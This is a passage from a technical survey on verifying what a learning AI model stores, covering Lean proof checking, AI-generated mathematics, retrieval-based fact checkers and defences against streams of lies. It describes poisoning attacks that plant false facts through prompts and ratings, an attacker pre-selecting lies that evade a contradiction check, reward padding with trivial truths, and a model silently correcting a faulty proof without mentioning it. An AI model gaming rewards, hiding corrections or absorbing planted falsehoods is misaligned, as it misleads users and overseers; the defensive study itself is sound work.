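A model can use the kernel to produce its own training data. At each point in a proof, Lean shows what remains to be proved. The model proposes several tactics, and Lean applies each one and returns either an error or a new, hopefully simpler goal. A search procedure decides which branches to follow. When a branch completes a proof that the kernel accepts, its steps become training examples. The improved model then tries harder theorems. According to Yao, Polu and colleagues at OpenAI first applied this loop to Lean.

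A proof checker's false-accept rate for formal theorems is close to zero, whereas about 7% of rewarded programs in the code experiments were wrong. However, the model learns nothing from true theorems that it cannot yet prove. A failed proof search is not evidence that a theorem is false, so the gate has to treat it as inconclusive.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof went further and learned while solving a problem. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the team first trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate mathematical prose into Lean. The model translated about one million problems. A Nature Asia press release (2025) on the later *Nature* article gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, so each problem seems to have yielded many translations. AlphaProof searched for a proof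 or a disproof of each statement, using the method of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Over several weeks, each proof that Lean verified strengthened the model for the next round.

DeepMind then tried the system on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. People translated the problems into Lean. Some problems ask for a number, but a formal statement must contain a definite claim, so AlphaProof proposed possible answers and tried to prove or disprove each one. The final formal statement of the contest's hardest problem, which asks for the smallest possible value of a constant, already contains the answer, 2.

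AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of the problem it was trying to solve, looked for proofs of them, and updated its weights on the verified ones until it found a full solution. For example, it might try to prove the claim only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit (Rute 2024, relaying an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind). An easier case often needs an idea that the full proof also needs, and after the update the model is more likely to try that idea on the original problem.

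Nobody had to supply answers for the variations. A false variation did no harm, because Lean would never accept a proof of it, and a verified disproof is as sound a lesson as a verified proof. This is the closest thing so far to a deployed model with an almost perfect gate on what it learns.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and the two combinatorics problems remained unsolved. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the work 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The learning was slow, because although the systems solved one problem within minutes, they took up to three days on others, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The contest also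 tested adaptation to single problems, so a model that carries its changes through months of unrelated work might have difficulties that did not arise here, such as forgetting.

### Later provers and rewards for single steps

Developers have since built provers in two main ways. Some train stronger models on Lean's verdicts, as with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and sometimes let the model's own reasoning replace the search. Others give a general-purpose model access to Lean without changing its weights. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, is Anthropic's Claude Code with extra Lean tools. The company Axiom Math ranked first on Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems in September 2026, with 264 solved.

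The usual training reward is 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else, which teaches a model little when nearly every attempt fails. Lean can provide more detailed feedback because its error messages show which tactic failed. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used these messages to score individual steps. In a failed proof, they gave one score to the steps before the first error and another to the failing step and every step after it. They counted the later steps as errors even if Lean reported no error in them, because they built on a failed step. They then added the step scores to the reward for the whole proof.

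They applied this to two existing provers of 7 billion parameters, allowing 64 attempts per problem:

| Starting model | MiniF2F, before and after | ProofNet, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | 56.7%, 59.2% | 19.1%, 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | 57.2%, 57.8% | 17.7%, 18.5% |

MiniF2F contains competition problems and ProofNet contains university-level ones. The gains are small, and some may come from the additional training rather than the step scores, although Kim and Yun report that their method beat training on whole-proof rewards in most settings.

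Step scores are less suited to deciding what a system should store. Lean accepts a valid step even if it doesn't advance the proof, so a system that stored every valid step would accumulate true but useless material. Kim and Yun also gave Lean 15 seconds to check each proof. During training, it does little harm if a correct proof that needs 20 seconds gets no reward, but a write gate should record the timeout as no verdict rather than a failure.

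### When the formal statement means something else

Most of what a deployed model processes is not written in Lean and must first be translated, usually by another language model, in a step called autoformalisation. Lean's kernel checks the translation but cannot check whether it matches the original.

Suppose the informal claim is that squaring any number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. This is true, since the square of one half is one quarter. A translator produces the statement below but declares *x* as a natural number (`Nat`) instead of a real number:

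```lean
theorem intended (x : Nat) (h₁ : 0 < x) (h₂ : x < 1) : x * x < x := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

No natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the two hypotheses contradict each other. The tactic `exfalso` abandons the goal and sets out to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, finds one. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because logic allows any conclusion to follow from a contradiction. For the same reason it accepts this:

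```lean
theorem nonsense (x : Nat) (h₁ : 0 < x) (h₂ : x < 1) : x + 1 = x := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

If a user had claimed that squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it *larger*, the same translation error would have produced a verified proof of a falsehood. Trying to disprove each statement, as AlphaProof does, would not help, because contradictory hypotheses make a statement provable, so it cannot be disproved. A gate can use the prover to try to derive an obvious falsehood from the hypotheses, and withhold its verdict if that succeeds. But a failed attempt doesn't prove that the hypotheses are consistent, so requiring an example that satisfies all of them is safer. Here, *x* = ½ would have exposed the wrong type at once.

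Besides introducing contradictory hypotheses, a translator can change a problem's meaning by adding a condition, weakening the conclusion, or misreading a word with two meanings. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that language models translated 25.3% of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle, another proof assistant. Models have improved greatly since then, but mistakes also survive in material that people have used for years. In 2025, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the formal and informal versions of the problems in MiniF2F, the benchmark that Kim and Yun used. They found discrepancies in more than half of the problems and published a corrected version. They also tested the whole process, from the informal problem through translation to proof, and counted a success only if the proof matched the original question. The best combination of models succeeded about 36% of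 the time, although published success rates for the separate stages were 97% for translation and 69% for proof.

The effect on a write gate depends on how often translation turns a false claim into a provable statement. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of incoming claims are false, translation turns 5% of those into statements the model can prove, and the model translates and proves 40% of the true claims. By the contamination formula, about 5% of the claims the gate admits would be false, even if the kernel makes no errors.

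Mistranslation does much less harm to a system that learns only to prove formal statements. If AlphaProof trained on a mistranslated olympiad problem, it still learned a valid proof of the mistranslated statement. Many mistranslated statements are useable as new exercises, though too many contradictory ones could teach a model to look for contradictions before doing any mathematics.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out another gap, between the formal proof and the written one. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with a faulty proof. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without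 mentioning the correction, and Lean accepted the proof. If a gate stored the original text because Lean accepted the formal proof, it would store a false factorisation as verified. A gate should therefore store only the formal statement and the formal proof, which are what Lean's kernel checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of arbitrary mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can solve in every case. That rules out a translator that is always right, but it doesn't show how often a good translator errs on ordinary text, which is the rate that matters for a gate.

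### Proofs about programs

Lean can also check proofs that a program meets its specification on every input.

A formal specification for `second_largest`, the faulty function from the section on tests, could require that, for every list with at least two different values, the output is in the list, is smaller than the maximum, and is at least as large as every other value below the maximum. The function violates the second requirement whenever the largest value appears twice, so no proof of its correctness exists and the gate could never accept it.

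But a specification could require only that the output be in the list and no larger than the maximum. A program that always returned the smallest value would satisfy it, and the kernel would accept a proof that it did. A specification can be incomplete, much like a test suite, although it is usually shorter and easier for a person to review.

Engineers have proved substantial programs correct, including the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. Yao notes that these projects required so much expert labor that formal verification remains rare in commercial software. Language models are reducing the labor required. Yao gave several models 423 specifications in Lean and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. GPT-5.4, which could search Lean's mathematical library and revise its work after errors, solved 95.0% of them within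 50 calls to the model. Yao concludes that the benchmark is nearly exhausted and that researchers need harder ones, drawn from modern code.

In that experiment, the specifications were already written. A user who asks for a faster report or a friendlier error message hasn't supplied one, and some of what the user wants may have no formal definition. For a deployed model, getting a specification may soon be harder than proving that the output meets it.

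### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, shows how far formal checking can keep up with AI-generated mathematics. It presents ten results from an internal version of Astra. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. All ten results came with a certificate.

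On October 6 the company posted a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most of the published results followed one fixed procedure. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company also promises there to publish more Lean proofs as it obtains them.

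According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation this time. OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction that some of the others "could have issues". In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists the results in his field and neighboring areas and marks each family that has a machine-checked Lean proof. OpenAI thus published both accepted candidates and those without a verdict, and labelled them.

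OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, bringing the total affected to 17 of 722, or 2.4%. This total includes only problems found by October 7, and the true number of faulty manuscripts is probably higher.

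Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report in *Scientific American* that experts had spotted it. In either case, people had to look for it. A kernel would reject a formal proof that depended on such an error, but the polynomial example shows that a correct Lean proof can accompany a paper that still contains one.

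Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, Infobae reports. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification. If he is right, a gate that accepted only formalised results would have held back a large amount of sound mathematics to keep out a smaller amount of faulty work. Human reviewers can't quickly check the proofs that lack Lean verification. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not follow the manuscript on one of his favorite problems.

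Independent researchers have looked more closely at the same model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI, which released the solution in September, says the model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different series. A bound on the pressure also differs in both form and proof.

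These mismatches do not show that the solution is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The formal theorem therefore has strong support, but human reviewers still need to check the argument in the paper.

On October 26, OpenAI announced further results. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The model produced that proof on October 16 and formalised it in Lean the next day, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). Three outside computer scientists are to lead its review. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI is withholding that 1,147-page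 proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

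## Checking factual claims against retrieved sources

Test suites and proof checkers can't verify facts about places, people and events, such as when a library closes. To confirm these, a checker has to find a document that states the same fact. The usual pipeline splits a text into single claims, drops those that can't be checked, searches for evidence on the rest, and compares each claim with what the search found. It then labels the claim "supported" or "contradicted", or gives no verdict. Language models do most of this work, so errors can enter at every step.

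### One passage, step by step

Suppose a student at the fictional Eastmoor University tells its assistant:

> Eastmoor opened a new reading room in its main library in 2019. It closes at eight on weekdays and is the nicest place on campus to work.

The passage makes three claims, about the opening year, the closing time and how nice the room is. The last two use the word "it", so the splitting step has to replace "it" with what it stands for. If the pronoun stays, there is nothing to search for. If the splitter writes "the main library closes at eight", the student never made that claim, so the verdict may be useless even if every later step works correctly.

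The pipeline drops the third claim because it is an opinion, and uses the other two as search queries. The first query finds a university press release from January 2019. The second finds the library's opening hours page, but the search engine's excerpt covers only the top line, which gives the main library's hours as 8:00 to 22:00. The reading room's hours are further down, so a pipeline that uses only excerpts misses them.

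A judge model then compares each claim with its evidence. The press release announces that the room *will* open in autumn 2019. The judge could mistake this for support, although the builders ran late and the room opened in March 2020. It might also count the 22:00 closing time as a contradiction, although that time applies to the whole building. On this evidence, both claims should get no verdict. A second search could find the notice of the 2020 opening, which contradicts the first claim. Opening the hours page would show that the reading room closes at 20:00, which supports the second. The gate would then write one of the three claims, preferably with the page's address and the date, since opening hours change.

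### VeriScore and its successors

Researchers first built these pipelines to grade long answers from language models. FActScore, from 2023, broke biographies into the shortest possible statements but left pronouns unresolved. SAFE, from 2024, added a step to resolve them, but it still extracted everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) limited extraction to verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" therefore remains a single claim.

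VeriScore uses a model to split text into claims. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to as it writes the claims. Three people compared the resulting lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and collects the titles and excerpts of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none.

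Some claims are hard to check this way. One example from Song and colleagues is the claim that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the win and evidence for the reputation do not together show that the win strengthened the reputation. Another is the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The researchers searched for a long time and found no evidence for or against it.

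Later work mostly tried to make the method more efficient or to avoid errors caused by splitting responses into claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a model, trained on VeriScore's output, that splits and checks a whole response in one call. FastFact (2025) saves searches by relying on the judge model's own knowledge for many claims. That may be acceptable for grading, but in a write gate it brings back the self-check that retrieval was supposed to replace.

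*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole. It lists the pairs of things that a sentence connects, such as a discoverer and a discovery, and treats them as a network. If the network is compact, a judge model checks the whole sentence at once. If the network has separate parts or a long chain of links, the judge checks each pair, writes a new claim for any pair that is still unresolved, and searches again.

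The comparison of the three approaches used 2,468 human-labeled sentences, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts in each class, averaged across the classes.

| Checker | Supported or not | Supported, refuted or not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| FastFact | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |

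Guessing would score 50% in the first column and 33% in the second. ElementCheck is better than VeriScore at telling refuted sentences from unproven ones, and it used about a third fewer searches. But a write gate only has to check whether a claim is supported, and VeriScore (2024) did that as well as ElementCheck.

### How much gets through

Wang and colleagues also report how many supported and unsupported sentences several versions of their checker recognised. These figures give each version's coverage and false-accept rate. "Unsupported" here includes sentences that human annotators could not confirm, some of which may be true. The last column shows the result of the contamination formula for a stream in which 30% of the sentences are unsupported.

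| Version | Coverage | False-accept rate | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one search | 94.5% | 83.9% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, second search for open parts | 88.9% | 48.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, complete ElementCheck | 86.5% | 44.0% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.1, complete ElementCheck | 67.0% | 20.2% | 11.4% |

With a single search, the gate filters out very little. Giving the judge twenty results instead of ten raised the false-accept rate to 89%, and passages from the full text of the top pages raised it to 91%, probably because they added more irrelevant text. A targeted second search worked much better. The stronger model halved the false-accept rate again, but also held back a third of the supported sentences.

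The phi4 judge that Metales and Grabenheinrich tested did far better, but its task was easier. The lies concerned well-known facts and the new facts came with the right source sentence, whereas ElementCheck had to find its evidence on the open web.

In *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, Jo (2026) had a large model read 17 documents overnight and write answers into a store that a small model on a laptop relays to users by day. The system checks each entry against its source document before storing it. In a test, the check blocked all ten corrupted entries and admitted all six sound ones. A checker that passed one corrupted entry in five would still block ten out of ten about 11% of the time, so the test doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. Jo expects subtler corruption to get past the check and has not disclosed how it works.

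### Errors in searching and reading

Even current models miss evidence that people find. *CIVI* (2026) tested ten leading models with web search on 4,097 questions about civic information. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3% correctly. On a sample of 150 questions, five people using an ordinary search engine with no time limit averaged 92.7%, while Gemini scored 77.3%. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), accuracy on questions about fresh news ranged from 11% to 90% across models, and allowing seven searches instead of one raised every model's accuracy, by 4 to 64.5 percentage points. Both benchmarks test question answering rather than claim checking, but a gate that stops after one search would presumably return "no verdict" on many claims it could have settled with more searches.

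A model can also find the right page and never open it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests for this failure using facts newer than the models' training data. It gives every model the same ten search results and counts how often a model answers from the excerpts alone. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could answer only 24 of 103 open questions about such facts.

AVeriTeC, a set of 4,568 real claims already checked by 50 fact-checking organisations, is a common test of verdicts. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 53.2% of one part of the set without evidence, while InFact and HerO, two systems that retrieve evidence, reached 72.4% and 75.2%. Both systems use models from 2024, so newer models may do better. A right verdict can also rest on poor evidence, so the competition built around AVeriTeC counts a verdict only if the evidence is good enough too (*Team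 HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), one system reached 0.536 out of 1 under this kind of scoring.

The same comparison found that systems that led on AVeriTeC did worse on climate claims than a simple classifier based on word frequencies. One reason is that their search methods suited about 33,000 web documents but failed on 394,000 scientific abstracts, and the irrelevant evidence they returned led to wrong verdicts. An operator therefore has to measure a gate's error rates on the kind of claims the gate will handle.

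A model can misjudge a claim even when it has the relevant study. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false health and science claims, each with the real study it misrepresented. In its best setting, Qwen3-32B called 77% of the claims incorrect, GPT-5 75% and Claude Opus 4.7 45%. Some of the other verdicts were "not enough information", which would not open a write gate, so the false-accept rates are lower than the remaining 23%, 25% and 55%. All the claims were false, so the test cannot show how many true claims the models would have rejected.

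Given the full study, GPT-5 called 33% of the claims incorrect under a short prompt but 75% under detailed fact-checking instructions. Under the detailed instructions, Claude returned the same verdict in all three runs on every claim, including the many it got wrong.

Retrieved evidence can also conflict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear tight masks for long periods. A panel of three judge models could have labelled the claim "conflicting" but returned "refuted" with 96% confidence. Across 150 AVeriTeC claims with conflicting evidence, the panel picked a side on 18.7%, and four newer judges, working alone, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. They also picked sides at similar rates when the evidence was insufficient.

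A gate would store such a claim only if a judge wrongly labelled it "supported", so these figures overstate the likely damage to a store. Two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of their failures when Xu asked them about it in a fresh session. That suggests a gate should ask separately whether the evidence conflicts. Xu's remedies, which included panel voting and confidence thresholds, all left a substantial share of the errors. Nobody has independently validated the "conflicting" labels.

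### Judges that overrule the source

A judge model's own beliefs affect how it compares an answer with a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured this effect by giving 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asking whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For example, if the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann or someone who never played football. A judge that followed its instructions would accept "Lehmann" whenever the reference was Lehmann.

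Many AI judges put their own knowledge ahead of the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the references were randomly swapped, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when the swaps were plausible. The most common error was rejecting a candidate answer that matched the reference. Accuracy barely dropped when the swapped reference agreed with what the judge already believed, so the judges understood the task.

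Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its largest drop from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points but helped with plausible swaps. Some models trained to reason did much better. Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49.3 points in ordinary mode but at most 13.8 in thinking mode, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8.

Despite GPT-5's result, *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that the later GPT-5.2's own beliefs still affected its answers when it was told to answer only from a supplied passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with them. This test was harder than that of Lee and colleagues, which required only matching a short answer, and some of its passages were absurd, such as one that attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party.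 GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error. When the researchers told it to ignore the passage and use only its own knowledge, a plausible contradicting passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

When a judge favors its own beliefs over the reference, a write gate usually loses the claims that would correct the model. The loss is smaller for facts that change often. Lee and colleagues found that judges deferred more readily to the reference on these facts, where their beliefs were weaker, and resisted most on settled ones. A judge that rejects a source for contradicting well-established science will sometimes be right, but its rejection mixes two questions, whether the source states the claim and whether the source is reliable. A gate that asks the judge only the first question, and uses a separate rule to decide which sources to trust, can at least show which check caused a rejection.

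### Training on a retrieval-based reward

All of these checkers can also supply a reward for reinforcement learning. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the model's answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and kept those that called for facts. For each prompt, they searched the web in advance and saved up to ten pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. During training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and Qwen3-32B compared the whole answer with those passages in one reading. Training then reinforced the better answers in each group, with a penalty for drifting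 too far from the original model.

Chen and colleagues made the reward binary because a model can raise a graded reward by padding its answer. Suppose an answer contains nine supported claims and one false one. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, the answer scores 0.90, and adding ten trivial truths raises the score to 0.95 without fixing the error. Under the binary reward, the answer scores 0 until the model removes the error.

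The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared the method with several others. The table gives results for the larger model. The hallucination rate is the share of claims in long answers that failed a check, or the share of short questions answered wrongly. The last column is the average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

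| Training method | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| Imitating the most factual of eight answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
| Learning a preference for more factual answers (DPO) | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| Reward from a judge of general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| VeriScore as graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
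| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

The smaller model improved by similar amounts, from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones, and its other skills slipped by half a point. The graded reward mainly hurt open-ended conversation, where the larger model's score on one test fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the binary reward. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore shifted towards vague and obviously true statements. Three compromises also did worse than the binary reward: VeriScore cut off at 0.5, the share of claims that nothing contradicted, and a rating from 0 to 10. The binary reward also has a weakness, since a short, empty answer contradicts nothing, and the model gave such answers when the penalty for drifting was too weak.

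Most of the gain came from the model withholding claims. In biographies, it went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). On a set of questions about obscure facts, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues made it guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, which suggests that it had learned which claims to withhold but almost no new facts.

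The reward also gives every answer a 1 when the search finds nothing relevant. This suits training, because no answer scores above the rest of its group and the update has nothing to reinforce. It doesn't suit a write gate, which under the same rule would store every claim that nothing contradicted. When people labelled 320 model-written claims for Song and colleagues, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. A gate that blocked only contradictions would store 311 of those claims, 43% of them inconclusive.

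### Sources that agree because they share an origin

Several pages that give the same fact are weaker evidence if they all took it from one source. If 5% of pages on a subject contain a particular error and each page errs independently, three given pages will all contain it about once in 8,000 cases. If two of them copied the third, all three will contain it once in 20. Neither VeriScore nor ElementCheck groups its search results by origin, and judge models don't naturally discount repetition. In a review of earlier work, Sun and colleagues list a majority bias, a tendency to trust the answer that more documents give.

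Copying between sources is common for ordinary reasons, even when no page is planted or out of date. News sites reprint the same press release. If the university moves the reading room's closing time from eight to nine, it will update its own page, but student guides and map listings will still give eight. A checker that counts pages would then find several supporting eight and one supporting nine.

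Pages written by language models cause a different problem, because they can turn an external check into a self-check. Suppose a deployed model tells a user something false, the user posts it on a website, and the gate later finds that page. The gate is then checking the model's claim against the model's own output. A page written by another model is only somewhat better evidence, because different models often make the same errors, as Kim and colleagues found. Two machine-written pages can therefore agree on an error without either having copied the other.

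Pages that cite each other are harder to spot, because a checker that looks only for a citation will find one on each page. For example, an encyclopaedia entry might contain an unsourced date, a journalist might take the date from the entry, and an editor might later cite the newspaper article in the entry as the source for the date.

A gate can reduce these errors by counting origins instead of pages. It can merge results with nearly identical wording, follow citations back to a page that explains how its author knows the fact, and ignore circular chains of citations. For many everyday claims, it can instead consult the body that decides the fact. For example, a library's own page is better evidence of its closing time than any number of guides. Paraphrased copies without links will still look independent, and a stricter rule requires more searches and leaves more claims without a verdict.

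Jo's system and Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate check a candidate against the document it came from. This catches cases where the model misquotes its source, but it does not catch errors that the model copies faithfully from the source.

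## Learning from a stream of claims that contains lies

The tests in the previous section scored checkers one claim at a time, so they did not measure what a model believes after it learns hundreds of claims through such a checker. Metales and Grabenheinrich ran the whole process, from a stream of true and false claims to a changed model, and switched parts of the gate on and off to see what each contributed.

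Deployed models do encounter such lies. In 2016, users corrupted within a day a chatbot that learned from its conversations. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant false facts using only prompts and ratings. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model give a false answer some of the time, then gives good ratings only to the false answers. A few hundred such ratings were enough to change how the model answered ordinary questions, even when the developers' data also contained honest ratings.

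### Four kinds of claim

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and trained only a LoRA adapter while the original weights stayed fixed. Metales and Grabenheinrich invented 120 people and gave each a birthplace, a profession, a language, an instrument and a sport, so the model could not know these facts in advance. For real facts they used CounterFact, a collection that pairs each fact with a plausible false version. A false version might be that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

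| Claims | Number in a stream with 30% lies | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| True facts about invented people | 400 | Write |
| Lies about invented people | about 85 | Hold back |
| Lies about real facts the model knows | about 85 | Hold back |
| Legitimate updates to real facts the model knows | 100 (later experiments only) | Write |

The updates came from the same collection as the lies about known facts. Metales and Grabenheinrich declared some of the false versions true in the test world, as if the facts had changed. Updates and lies therefore look alike to the model, and only a check against a trusted source can distinguish them.

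Each claim appeared twice, in shuffled order, and the model processed the stream in chunks of 16. For each chunk, the adapter trained for eight steps on the claims that passed the gate, mixed with claims accepted earlier. After the stream, a fact about an invented person counted as learned if the model ranked the true value first among the 12 to 18 possible values, which happens by chance about 6% of the time. For real facts, the test was whether the model preferred the true version to the false one. The model *absorbed* a lie if it preferred the lie after learning.

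### Surprise

The first check selects claims that the model gives a low probability, with the aim of skipping what it has already learned. The check averages the negative logarithm of the model's probability for each word fragment of the claim's value. A claim passes if the average is above 1.0, which corresponds to a probability below about 37% per fragment.

When surprise was the only check, the model absorbed 84 to 93% of all lies in the stream, depending on how many lies it contained. Lies about known facts always pass the surprise check, and the model absorbed 99 to 100% of them. It absorbed 68 to 86% of lies about invented people.

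Metales and Grabenheinrich added a learner that picked the same number of claims from each chunk at random, to separate the effect of surprise from the effect of training on any claims at all. Lies made up 254 and 257 of every 1,000 claims in the two learners' training data, which is their share of the stream once the updates are included. Selecting by surprise therefore didn't raise contamination, but the surprise-driven learner absorbed 99.5% of the lies about known facts, compared with 88.9% for the random one, even though it trained on 86 fewer claims per run.

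This result should not count against every use of surprise. The baseline is a simplified version of a method for preventing forgetting from *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025). The full method trains on all the new material and uses surprise only to choose which old examples to keep and rehearse, in a buffer of 2% of the data. Hazard and colleagues tested it on standard collections of labelled text, such as news articles and product reviews, where lies were not the problem. If a lie reached such a system, though, it would probably be chosen for rehearsal.

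### Contradiction with the original model

The second check compares the claim with what the model believed before it learned anything from users. The original model answers the question itself, and the check calculates

gap = surprise of the claim − surprise of the model's own answer.

It holds the claim back if the gap is 6 or more, meaning that fragments of the claim are on average about 400 times less probable than fragments of the model's own answer. In a pilot, Metales and Grabenheinrich calculated the gap with the updated model instead of the original. That version held back 46% of true claims, because the adapter had become overconfident about patterns it had just learned.

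The check needs no judge and no source, and it stops many lies about known facts. Used with surprise alone, it cut the share of these lies that the model absorbed from nearly 100% to 24%. But it also held back 27% of true new facts, some of them because of how the question was worded. After "The profession of X is", the model gives a high probability to "a" or "an", so it gives a low probability to a claim that begins with "nurse".

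The check could not detect lies about invented people, because the model had no belief for them to contradict. It also barely distinguished lies about known facts from legitimate updates. On fresh data it held back 77% of those lies and 75% of the updates. In random pairs of one lie and one update, the lie had the larger gap 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the model learned something false before release, the check will also hold back corrections to it.

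Metales and Grabenheinrich found that the original model's confidence in its own answer, calculated without looking at the claim, separated lies about known facts from true new facts about as well as the gap did. So the check mostly detects that a claim concerns something the model knows about. It is still useful for sorting claims. Placed before the judge, it reduced judge calls by 43%, but about 180 claims per run then waited for review, and nobody measured how much work that review would take.

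An attacker with a copy of the original model can run the check in advance and submit only the lies that pass. About 23% of lies about known facts pass the check. The check and a judge model, phi4, together let through 2.6% of all such lies, but 11.5% of those the attacker selected this way.

### Judges

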